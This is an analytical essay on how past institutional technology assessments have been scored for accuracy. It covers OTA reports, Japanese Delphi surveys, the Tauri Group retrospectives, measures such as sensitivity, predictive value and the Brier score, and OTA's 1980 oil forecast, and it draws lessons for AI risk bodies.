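# How accurate institutional technology assessments have been, and what follows for AI risk bodies

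## What institutional technology assessments are and what they claim

A technology assessment is a formal study in which a public body tries to work out what a technology will be able to do and what effects it will have. The US Army Air Forces received an early one in 1945, and the United States Congress set up an office for them in 1972. Ministries, parliaments, energy agencies and safety regulators in many countries now publish them routinely. Many are old enough to compare with what happened.

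The term also has a narrower sense. The futurist Joseph Coates first defined it formally in 1976, according to the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) in *Technology Assessment*. He meant policy studies of how introducing, extending or modifying a technology may affect society, emphasizing consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, uses a broader definition in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) that adds effects on the environment and the economy and includes present consequences as well as foreseen ones.

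Both definitions take the technology as given and concern its effects. The US National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), describes technology forecasting as predicting whether and when someone will invent a useful machine, material or process, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. A public body usually needs both kinds of analysis, since nobody can judge a device's effects without some idea of when it will arrive and how many people will use it. In its wider sense, "technology assessment" covers both.

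An institutional technology assessment differs from a columnist's prediction in having a commission, a mandate, a panel and a published report. The National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992) had all four. In March 1988 an assistant secretary of the US Army asked the Council, which convenes expert panels for the government, to study how much advanced technologies would matter to the Army. The Council formed eight technology groups, each of which assessed the state of the art in one area and forecast how it would develop. Eight more panels, whose members came mostly from industry, used the results to work out what the Army might build.

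The commission, mandate, panel and report each make an assessment easier to check later. The commission sets the question, the mandate sets who must answer it and how far they may go, the panel identifies who answered, and the report preserves the wording. A pundit, by contrast, can choose an easier question or remember an old prediction too generously. At GAO, staff settle the scope with the congressional committee that requested the study, consult outside experts and invite comments on the draft. GAO's mandate also limits the advice it can give. Its audits often make recommendations, but its technology assessments may offer only "policy options", which are possible actions that GAO lists without endorsing any.

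None of this ensures that an assessment is accurate. Whoever commissions a study can influence the question it addresses, and panellists who work in an industry have a stake in its prospects.

### The institutions that make them

The best-known technology assessment bodies serve legislatures. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, was the early model, and Europe's parliaments have since built their own. According to the *Organisational rules* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990, some parliaments have a standing committee of members of parliament, some have a unit inside the parliamentary administration, and some rely on an independent institute with a mandate to advise them. EPTA had 23 members in November 2026, including the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) as a non-voting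 associate.

National survey programmes ask many more people. They are a type of foresight exercise, a programme, usually national, that gathers expert views on future technology to guide policy and research funding. Japan has run one roughly every five years since 1971, and the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024) lists first exercises in Germany, South Korea, Britain and France between 1992 and 1994. Japan's main instrument is the Delphi survey, a questionnaire that experts answer two or more times, seeing a summary of the group's earlier answers in between. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method because a forceful speaker can sway a whole committee. Answers are anonymous, and the organisers usually report the median.

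For Japan's 2019 survey, 74 experts drew up 702 topics and 5,352 people answered, according to *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). The twelfth survey was to cover about 836 topics and look ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's call for respondents (2024). More than 4,700 experts took part, writes the science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (2026), and NISTEP published the summary report in March 2026. Only part of such an exercise is forecasting. Okamura, Ogura and Kuroki (2025), who ran the scenario part of the twelfth survey, distinguish futures that could happen, futures that citizens would like, and futures that experts find plausible. The Delphi questionnaire deals with the last of these.

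Military advisory panels have the longest history. The National Research Council traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, which a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. A current example is *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, which NATO's science organisation wrote to help members understand how new technology will affect their political options, forces and operations.

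Assessments by energy and safety agencies are mostly numerical. The US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency publish projections of demand, prices and generating capacity, often under several sets of assumptions about policy. Nuclear regulators and their contractors estimate how often a reactor will have a type of accident that may never have happened before.

The newest kind is the AI risk body, a public institute or appointed expert panel that assesses the capabilities and dangers of artificial intelligence. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The older offices do some of this work too. EPTA's list of its members' new projects includes a German study of the potential and risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

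### Seven kinds of claim

Some practitioners would object to grading these studies for accuracy. According to IAIA, technology assessment was meant to spot trends and risks early enough for someone to act, not to predict exact effects and their dates. The National Research Council argued in 2010 that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than without it. This view has some merit, since an army can prepare sensibly for a weapon that arrives five years late. But the Council also conceded that people can tell good decisions from bad ones only in hindsight. And an official who acts on a warning relies on it being right about something, even if only about which of two dangers is larger.

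An assessment has to be right about different things depending on the kind of claim it makes. The examples below are all invented and concern driverless lorries.

| Kind of claim | What it states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility claim | Something will be technically possible | A lorry will be able to drive from Hamburg to Munich in ordinary traffic with nobody aboard |
| Timing claim | When it will happen | A lorry will first make that trip by the end of 2032 |
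| Quantity claim | How much or how fast: a number or a trend | The cost of driverless haulage per kilometre will fall by 8% a year until 2035 |
| Adoption claim | How widely people will use it | In 2040 driverless lorries will carry a third of Germany's road freight |
| Effect claim | What the technology will do to people, the economy or the environment | Driverless lorries will halve the number of driving jobs and draw freight off the railways |
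| Rare-disaster claim | How probable a severe and unusual event is | The chance that a software fault causes a fatal pile-up of more than fifty vehicles is 1 in 2,000 a year |
| Attention claim | A topic deserves study, money or watching | The transport ministry should look into the remote hijacking of lorries |

The National Research Council's definition of forecasting covers the first four kinds of claim, and Coates's definition of assessment concerns the fifth. Rare-disaster claims come mainly from safety engineering. Attention claims appear nearly everywhere, often in the same paragraph as the other kinds.

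A feasibility claim without a date is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always wait longer. Japan's questionnaire avoids this by asking about feasibility and timing in a single question. According to MEXT, the ministry to which NISTEP belongs, experts choose the period in which a topic will be technically realised somewhere in the world, from a list of periods, most of them five years long, or they tick "already realised", "will not be realised" or "don't know". Ticking "will not be realised" denies feasibility, and choosing a future period makes a timing claim. For military planners, timing is often what matters most. Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, describes the scientist's job as giving a best estimate of how long each capability will take to mature.

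Timing and adoption are easy to confuse. In its 2019 survey, NISTEP asked for two dates per topic, one for technical realisation and one for social realisation. The dates for "agricultural robots to replace humans" were 2026 and 2029. NISTEP defines social realisation as the point at which the technology can serve as a product or service, which may be well before it is widely used. The 2029 date is therefore a forecast of when farmers could buy the robot and doesn't cover how many would. Other topics in the survey specify a level of use. One is that people will make at least 30% of their everyday payments in a blockchain currency outside central banks' control, so a date for that topic is a forecast of adoption. Readers have to check the topic's wording as well as the column heading to know which kind of claim a date belongs to.

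Unlike the first two kinds of claim, quantity claims can be wrong by a little or a lot. If a price turns out to be 110, a forecaster who projected 100 did better than one who projected 300. Many quantity claims extend a past trend, as Moore's law does for the processing power of computers. The National Research Council warns that this method depends on the causes of the past trend staying in place.

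Effect claims are hard to predict and to confirm because they rest on long causal chains. Coates used television as an example in 1971, which IAIA retells. In his account, people with a set at home went less often to local clubs, saw less of their neighbours and grew isolated. They came to depend on their spouses for company, and eventually more of them divorced. Each link is plausible, but a forecaster in 1945 would have had to get all of them right, and even afterwards it is hard to show that television caused the divorces rather than something else that changed in those years. Surveys of technology also contain effect claims, such as the topic in NISTEP's 2019 list that AI will automate most work and leave about 30% of the working generation without a job.

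A rare-disaster claim is about how often the disaster happens, so one event or one quiet decade is weak evidence of whether the claim was correct. Ten years without an accident are almost as likely if the yearly chance is one in a thousand as if it is one in a million.

Unlike the other kinds of claim, attention claims can be reasonable even if nothing happens. The Japanese surveys ask experts to rate how important each topic is to the country, and NISTEP converts the answers into a score with a maximum of 2. The scores reflect the experts' priorities when they were asked. Koiwai reports that a lightweight sensor for quickly detecting infections scored 1.00 in 2019 and 1.44 in 2021, during the pandemic. Leaving a topic off the list is also a judgement about what deserves attention. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the surveys' archive of some 10,000 topics for "AI" and "artificial intelligence"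 and found no matches in the 2010 survey and 44 in the twelfth.

A sentence in an assessment usually makes more than one kind of claim. For example, "Cheap driverless lorries will put most hauliers out of business by 2035" combines a feasibility claim, a loose quantity claim ("cheap"), an effect claim and a date, and some of these could turn out right and others wrong.

### Why the record matters to AI risk bodies

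AI risk bodies make claims of all seven kinds, and they have to make them early. A finding that a model could help an amateur build a weapon is most useful before any amateur has tried. But Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that lawmakers and officials often ask for evidence of harm before they will act. A body that waits for that evidence can't serve as an early warning. One that speaks sooner is asking them to trust its judgement, and they can reasonably ask how good such judgements have been.

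The AI bodies are too new for their own records to show how accurate their forecasts are. The first government AI safety institutes date from late 2023, and much of what such bodies forecast has a horizon (the number of years between making a forecast and the date it concerns) that has not yet passed. A ten-year forecast made when the first institutes opened could not be checked until late 2033. Some short-range forecasts of what models would be able to do can already be checked, but the larger claims about jobs, catastrophic accidents or loss of control mostly cannot.

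The older institutions were in the same position once, and the dates for many of their claims have now passed. Japan's first survey is 55 years old, and *STAR 21* was about the Army of the twenty-first century, which is a quarter over. AI models differ from driverless lorries, reactors and batteries, and AI has recently changed faster than most of the technologies in those studies, so a hit rate (the share of forecasts that came true) for battery forecasts cannot simply be applied to AI. AI institutes can also test a finished model, whereas a panel in 1945 had to imagine the missile. Findings about people and procedure carry over better, such as how experts judge dates in their own field, how a sponsor's interests affect a panel's conclusions, and how often a report's wording is too loose for anyone to mark it right or wrong.

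## How a past forecast is scored

To score an old assessment, someone has to extract its statements, drop those too vague to judge, reword the rest, decide what would count as true, find people to mark each statement true or false, and calculate the percentage marked true. Every step involves a choice, and a different choice can double or halve that percentage.

The best-documented attempts to score past forecasts come from the Tauri Group, a US analysis firm that later became Bryce Space and Technology. In 2011 it checked about 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon's research office. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the results. Carie Mullins, a co-author of that paper, wrote up a larger sample in 2012. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same method to forecasts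 with horizons of ten years or more, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

### From a report to a list of statements

For the 2012 report, analysts reviewed 300 documents and extracted 2,279 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). They considered 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, but could establish the outcomes of only 1,055. The 2018 study began with 769 forecasts from 16 documents. Analysts rejected eight as unassessable and could not settle about 43% of the rest because they lacked time or good evidence.

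By Mullins's count, 152 of the 435 settled forecasts came true, or 35%. With the unsettled forecasts included, the figure would be 20% if all of them had failed and 63% if all had come true. Neither extreme is likely, but the settled forecasts probably aren't a random sample, since the forecasts that people can check tend to concern things that statistical agencies count.

Vague statements drop out even earlier. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples from the files of the 2018 study, which Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't define how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access"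 between 1971 and 1991, could be true of quite different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

A hit rate therefore covers only the forecasts in a report that are specific enough to score. A panel can avoid recorded misses by writing vaguely, because vague statements are not counted. This is a particular problem for official assessments. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others, although they came true about as often.

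A vague forecast can still be scored if the judges are named in advance. Open Philanthropy cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether either of two groups would have "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its new nuclear technology produced excess heat. The question named two people who would decide, and three physicists who would vote if those two disagreed. This ensured that the question would have an answer, although forecasters also had to predict how the judges would see the evidence.

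### Rewording, and what counts as true

Most forecasts need some editing before anyone can score them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the year 2020. Many had caveats, of the form "it is possible, if research Z makes enough progress, that technology X will be available". Kott and Perconti reworded these as "technology X will be available by 2020". A forecaster who had only called X possible therefore gets full credit if it arrived and full blame if it didn't. Since most of the 81 statements came true, the change probably raised the forecasters' overall score. It also turned conditional forecasts into unconditional ones. If nobody funded research Z, the original statement was never tested, and a careful scorer would leave it out.

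Mullins used a different editing rule, which put some forecasters at a disadvantage. Her team read nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, a forecaster wrote that the stations for communicating with deep-space probes would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. Open Philanthropy points out in its notes on the study that analysts marked this wrong, with an error of 13 years, because those antennas had been in place since 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would be registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the forecast counted as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early under the study's rule. Other statements, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, don't predict when something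 will first happen.

The rule in question is a window around the forecast date:

**A forecast succeeds if |actual year − forecast year| ≤ 0.3 × horizon**

For a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000, the horizon is ten years and the window runs from 1997 to 2003. The window for a thirty-year forecast extends nine years on each side of the predicted date. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range instead.

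Other scorers treat dates differently. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed somewhere in the world in 2020 or earlier, even if no army had put it into regular service. The reviews of Japan's surveys go further and report a realisation rate, which counts topics realised fully or in part by the time of review, whatever year the experts forecast. Suppose a panel forecast in 2022 that a driverless lorry would first make a certain trip in 2032:

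| First trip happens in | Window of ±30% (2029 to 2035) | On or before the forecast date | At a review in 2040, whatever the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | False | True | True |
| 2034 | True | False | True |
| 2036 | False | False | True |

Three such forecasts with these three outcomes would have a hit rate of 33% under each of the first two rules, though each rule would count a different forecast as the hit, and 100% under the last. Readers need to know which rule each study used before they can compare figures from different studies.

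To be scored, a forecast needs a clear definition of the event as well as a date. In Mullins's example, flying cars existed by 2010 but were not commonplace, so whether a forecast of them came true depends on which it meant. Sometimes what was forecast can no longer be measured. Her team had to score forecasts about places that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, and forecasts of gross national product, a measure that had since fallen out of use.

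### Judging and adding up

Mullins's analysts looked for two independent sources on each event, and a senior analyst then checked the result. They also recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed. Only 22% of the 435 forecasts needed none, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot, so even in a careful study, a large share of the scores depend partly on the analyst's judgment.

The choice of raters therefore matters. Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, used ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the Army. Some of the forecasts came from an Army project. The raters knew the subject, but someone who has spent twenty years on military technology may be generous in judging its progress. Without outside raters scoring the same statements, we can't tell how large that effect was.

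Raters also disagree, so a forecast's score depends on how their answers are combined. Eight raters judged the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0, for an average of 0.84. Kott and Perconti preferred to use the prevailing answer, here 1, giving more weight to the raters they thought most knowledgeable.

The hit rate also depends on how partly correct statements are counted. If six statements out of ten are true, two are half true and two are false, the hit rate is 60% if half-true statements get no credit, 70% if they get half credit and 80% if they get full credit. Kott and Perconti scored their 81 statements in several ways and got 76%, 81% and 89%.

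Even a hit rate that everyone accepts is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build a good record by predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. It helps to compare the panel with a naive forecast of the same things, such as a straight extension of the past trend or a poll of educated people taken at the time, but such comparisons rarely exist. The Tauri Group compared its forecasts with a theoretical random guess, and six of eight forecasting methods in the 2012 report beat it, according to New Space Economy. But a random guess is easy to beat, and Muehlhauser did not find the group's model of it convincing.

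### What the Tauri Group studies found

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes that might affect accuracy and found that only two, the forecasting method and the horizon, made a statistically significant difference. Kott and Perconti report that forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded about 38% of the time, and those with horizons of eleven years or more only 14%. Success was less common at longer horizons even though the 30% rule allows a larger error there. A fifteen-year forecast could be wrong by four and a half years and still succeed, while a five-year forecast could be wrong by only a year and a half.

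Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, whether or not on the predicted date. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This makes sense, since an expert may know that a problem can be solved and who is working on it, while the date also depends on money, regulation and customers. But the forecasters chose their own topics, so the experts may have picked events that were more likely to happen.

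They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins defines the error as the gap between the forecast date and the date when the event occurred, so the average excludes forecasts of events that have never occurred. Those forecasts were all too early or simply wrong, so the finding may understate how optimistic forecasters were.

The 2012 report used a larger sample and again found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous systems were more accurate than those about other technologies, though the reason was not clear from the data. The analysts also tried and failed to build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed.

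The 2018 study complicates the finding about horizon, because success varied little among forecasts of ten years or more. The rate was 34% for exactly ten years, 33% for eleven to twenty and 36% beyond twenty. Under the same window, technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% for long horizons in the earlier study. One possible reason is that Muehlhauser had picked the documents for signs of serious analysis. The earlier study also left out horizons above twenty years as outliers. Whatever the reason, 14% is a poor figure to quote as the general success rate of long-range forecasting.

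The differences between methods looked clear at first:

| Method | Forecasts settled | Succeeded | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 38 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 15 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% | 1 |

The table may be comparing decades, subjects or individual reports rather than methods. As the last column shows, almost all the expert forecasts came from one RAND survey of 1964, and half of the successes for quantitative trends came from one NASA report on space. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. A firmer result is that trend-based forecasts did better than expert opinion in different samples across the Tauri Group's work, though none of its studies had both methods forecast the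 same events. Mullins also cites earlier studies, some from outside technology, that found quantitative methods more accurate.

### Misses and false alarms

All these figures exclude misses, the important events that an assessment did not foresee, because they cover only what the forecasters wrote. Kott and Perconti call missing a technology just as serious as wrongly predicting one, and say that leaving out misses is perhaps the most profound limitation of their own study.

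Counting a forecaster's misses requires a second list of everything that turned out to matter, drawn up without looking at the forecasts. Doctors evaluate medical tests in a similar way, and *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) applied their method to the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave early warning of new health technologies in Britain. The study compared the centre's predictions of impact with experts' opinions of the actual impact three to five years later.

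The table below fits the percentages they published. The counts are a reconstruction from those percentages and may be off by one or two.

| | Technology had an impact | Technology had no such impact |
|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 5 | 31 |
| Centre predicted none | 2 | 84 |

Four measures come out of a table like this:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of things that mattered which the forecasters flagged: 5 ÷ 7 = 71%.
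- **Specificity** is the share of things that did not matter which they left unflagged: 84 ÷ 115 = 73%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of warnings that proved right: 5 ÷ 36 = 14%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of all-clears that proved right: 84 ÷ 86 = 98%.

The hit rate in the earlier studies is close to the positive predictive value, because nearly every statement in them predicts that something will happen. The centre did badly by that measure, since about six in seven of its warnings were false alarms. But it flagged most of the technologies that went on to have an impact, and reading its 36 warnings would have taken far less work than following all 122 technologies. Simpson and colleagues judged this level of accuracy acceptable. Their estimate of sensitivity is very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%, because so few technologies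 had an impact.

The same table shows that a simple share of correct answers can be misleading. The centre was right about 89 of the 122 technologies, or 73%. A forecaster who predicted no impact for every technology would have been right 94% of the time, but would have missed every technology that did have an impact.

The predictive value of a warning also depends on how common the event is, as *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* sets out for systems that detect animal disease. With P for the share of cases in which the event occurs:

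**Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × P) ÷ [sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P)]**

In the table, P is about 6%, which gives the 14% above. If 30% of the technologies had had an impact, a centre with the same skill would have been right in 53% of its warnings. A body that warns of rare events will therefore issue many warnings about events that don't happen, even if its methods are sound.

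The centre can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it issues a warning. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* pooled studies of disease-warning systems and found a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 97%, although results varied widely between settings. At a P of 6%, more than half of such a system's warnings would be correct. But its task is easier than the centre's because it looks for outbreaks that have already begun.

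The centre existed to help the health service control the adoption of new technologies, so Simpson and colleagues caution that some of its 31 apparent errors may have been technologies that had little impact because the centre had warned about them. The same problem arises with any warning. A warning is a false alarm only if the event would not have happened without it, and the table can't show which of the 31 were false alarms in this sense. Simpson and colleagues also note that the experts who judged impact afterwards could be wrong.

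### Forecasts with probabilities

Marking a statement true or false works poorly if its author was unsure. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters mostly either give no degree of confidence or use words like "possibly" and "likely" that mean very different things to different people. Open Philanthropy retells a case from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

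For forecasts with numbers, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

**Brier score = average of (p − o)²**

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70%, and 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

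A forecaster's calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, so scorers also measure discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. In an invented example, three panels forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. The first two panels agree on which five events are likely and which five are unlikely. Four of the events they think likely happen, as does one they think unlikely.

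| Panel | Calibration score (lower is better) | Discrimination score (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% for the likely group and 20% for the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Says 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Says 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the first panel, eight events go the expected way and score 0.04 each, and two go the other way and score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. The second panel sorts the events just as well but is overconfident, with an average gap of 20 percentage points between the probabilities it gives and how often the events happen. The third panel is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless. In general, the Brier score equals calibration minus discrimination plus *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of events that happened. Here the last term is 0.25 for all the panels. A naive forecaster who knows only that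 half of such events happen would also score 0.25, and the first panel's score is 36% lower.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts on world politics in this way. According to Open Philanthropy, their calibration score was 0.023 for forecasts one or two years ahead and 0.026 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead, which means the probabilities they gave differed from how often the events happened by an average of roughly 15 and 16 percentage points. Their discrimination score fell from 0.027 to 0.021. At the longer range, non-experts had the same discrimination score as the experts and slightly better calibration. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* later found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

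An institution can score its own forecasts if it states probabilities from the start. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions about its grants and related events, and staff had scored 743 of the 1,345 that were ready to score. They found no clear relationship between a prediction's accuracy and how far ahead it looked. However, they cautioned that this might apply only to the questions they had chosen to ask, and only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead.

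### Whether accuracy is the right test

Some specialists think scoring forecasts for accuracy is misdirected effort. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, Gene Rowe and George Wright argued in their 2011 introduction to a journal issue on the Delphi method that accuracy may be a poor benchmark and that the consensus experts reach may be the more valuable product. The National Research Council likewise preferred to ask whether a forecast leads to better decisions. *Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) had already listed validity and utility as separate things to evaluate.

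A plain hit rate is the wrong test for a claim that a problem deserves attention, because such a claim can be useful even when the forecast is inaccurate. Firms and ministries can use a survey to agree on which problems to fund, and so coordinate their work, even if every date in it is wrong. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look inaccurate afterwards, but it is more useful than an accurate forecast of the disaster.

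Consensus is a weaker defence because experts can agree and be wrong together, and a government that follows them then has nobody preparing for the alternative. The National Research Council itself reports researchers' concern that the Delphi method's emphasis on consensus suppresses valuable information. An official who uses an assessment's date or cost in a budget still needs that figure to be roughly right.

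Claims about which technologies deserve attention can also be scored. The British centre's job was to direct attention, so Simpson and colleagues could test it by counting how many of the technologies that mattered had been on its list. This test requires a record of what the forecasters considered and set aside, which many exercises don't publish. According to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, there is still no standard guidance for reporting how health technology scanners find, select and rank their topics.

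## Assessments written for legislatures

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents for Congress between 1972 and 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Most of the dates in them have now passed, but many of the forecasts are still hard to mark right or wrong, partly because of how OTA worked. This makes it harder to use them to test how well a legislature's advisers foresee technology.

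### How OTA worked

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because its members felt at a disadvantage against the executive branch, which had its own scientists. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The founding act gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

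*The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) electronic archive of its work, describes how a study began. The chair of a congressional committee requested the study, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's staff checked that they could answer the question and that both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, which decided whether to approve it.

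For every major study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. The panel met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views, so it did not ask the panel to reach a consensus, and OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions. Outside experts also reviewed the draft, and the board had to authorise its release. The process took one to two years. OTA had a staff of about 200, and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops.

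The reports typically set out several options for Congress and explained what each might achieve, without recommending one. GAO's technology assessments now do the same.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Critics argued that other agencies and universities could do the same work. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. By then GAO had taken over part of the job, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

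### What the format does to forecasts

A report built around policy options has to forecast a different future for each one. Suppose an office tells a parliament that driverless lorries will carry a third of road freight by 2040 if the state pays for special lanes, and a tenth if it doesn't. If parliament pays for all the lanes or none of them, nobody will learn whether the forecast for the other option was accurate. If it pays for half, neither forecast can be tested.

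The panels probably had a similar effect. An office that has invited opposing views from a manufacturer and a trade union, and needs approval from a board split evenly between two parties, has good reason to publish a range or a list of possible consequences. That may well be honest when experts disagree, but such a list is very hard to score for accuracy.

OTA wasn't unusual in this. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, notes that many old forecasts are too ambiguous to tell whether they came true. It also describes how George Wise, in 1976, sorted a large number of forecasts he could judge into 18 fields of technology. The share that were right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best field, so even if every OTA report were scored, the results would need to be compared subject by subject.

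Nobody appears to have gone through the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) reports systematically and counted which forecasts came true. The Congressional Research Service lists complaints that OTA's reports took too long, cost too much, were sometimes biased, served a narrow group in Congress and dealt unevenly with ethical and social implications, but it doesn't list inaccurate forecasts. OTA's admirers also tended to judge it on grounds other than accuracy. Hill (1996), in *The congressional office of technology assessment*, credits Congress's stewardship with an "uneasy but effective marriage" of expert advice and democratic participation.

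The later European parliamentary offices, which owed much to OTA's example, have also tended to judge their work by its influence. TAMI, a joint project of several European institutes in the early 2000s, classified the effects of an assessment by whether it added to knowledge, shaped opinions or led to action, all of which an assessment could do while being wrong about the technology.

### The oil memorandum of 1980

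*World Petroleum Availability 1980-2000* (1980), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), is unusually easy to check because it gave numerical ranges for 1985 and 2000. OTA wrote it after the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for a review of global energy trends. OTA examined the reserves, plans and politics of each main producer and added up the results. The ranges assumed political stability in the main exporting countries.

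The table compares some of them with official figures. The actual figures for the United States come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* and the rest from its *Annual Energy Review 2003*. All are in millions of barrels a day and include the liquids that come with natural gas, as OTA's did. The total for OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, includes Saudi Arabia.

| Producer | OTA's range for 1985 | Actual, 1985 | OTA's range for 2000 | Actual, 2000 |
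|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.2–8.5 | 10.6 | 4–7 | 7.7 |
| OPEC | 28.5–35 | 17.1 | 27–37 | 31.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.1–11.1 | 3.8 | 9.1–12.6 | 9.2 |
| Mexico | 3–4 | 3.0 | 3.5–5.5 | 3.4 |
| North Sea (Britain and Norway) | 2.8–4 | 3.5 | 2–3.5 (all Western Europe) | 5.8 |

Four of the ten ranges contain the actual figure, and the one for Mexico in 2000 missed by only about 50,000 barrels a day. The forecasts for 2000 did no worse than those for 1985, even though OPEC's output had collapsed and recovered in the meantime. So some of that success was probably luck.

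The largest error by far was in the forecast of OPEC's output in 1985. OPEC produced 11 million barrels a day less than the low end of OTA's range, and OTA had thought even the low end unlikely. Saudi Arabia was at peace, yet its crude oil production fell by 6.1 million barrels a day between 1979 and 1985, about twice as much as Iran's and Iraq's combined. That weakens the argument that the forecast was never tested because it was conditional on political stability and Iran and Iraq had gone to war two months before OTA published.

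A better explanation is that customers bought less oil. The price of Saudi crude rose from $13 a barrel at the start of 1979 to $34 at the start of 1982, American consumption fell by 15% between 1979 and 1985, and Saudi Arabia cut production to hold the price up. OTA concentrated on how much oil the exporters could and would sell, and gave too little thought to how much customers would want to buy.

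OTA made the opposite mistake about the United States, where actual production in 2000 exceeded its top figure. That figure already assumed that companies would add a billion barrels a year to proven reserves and make extensive use of enhanced recovery, which means injecting heat or chemicals to get more oil out of old fields. OTA was further off about Western Europe. Britain and Norway alone produced far more in 2000 than the upper limit of its range for the whole region, partly because offshore technology had improved.

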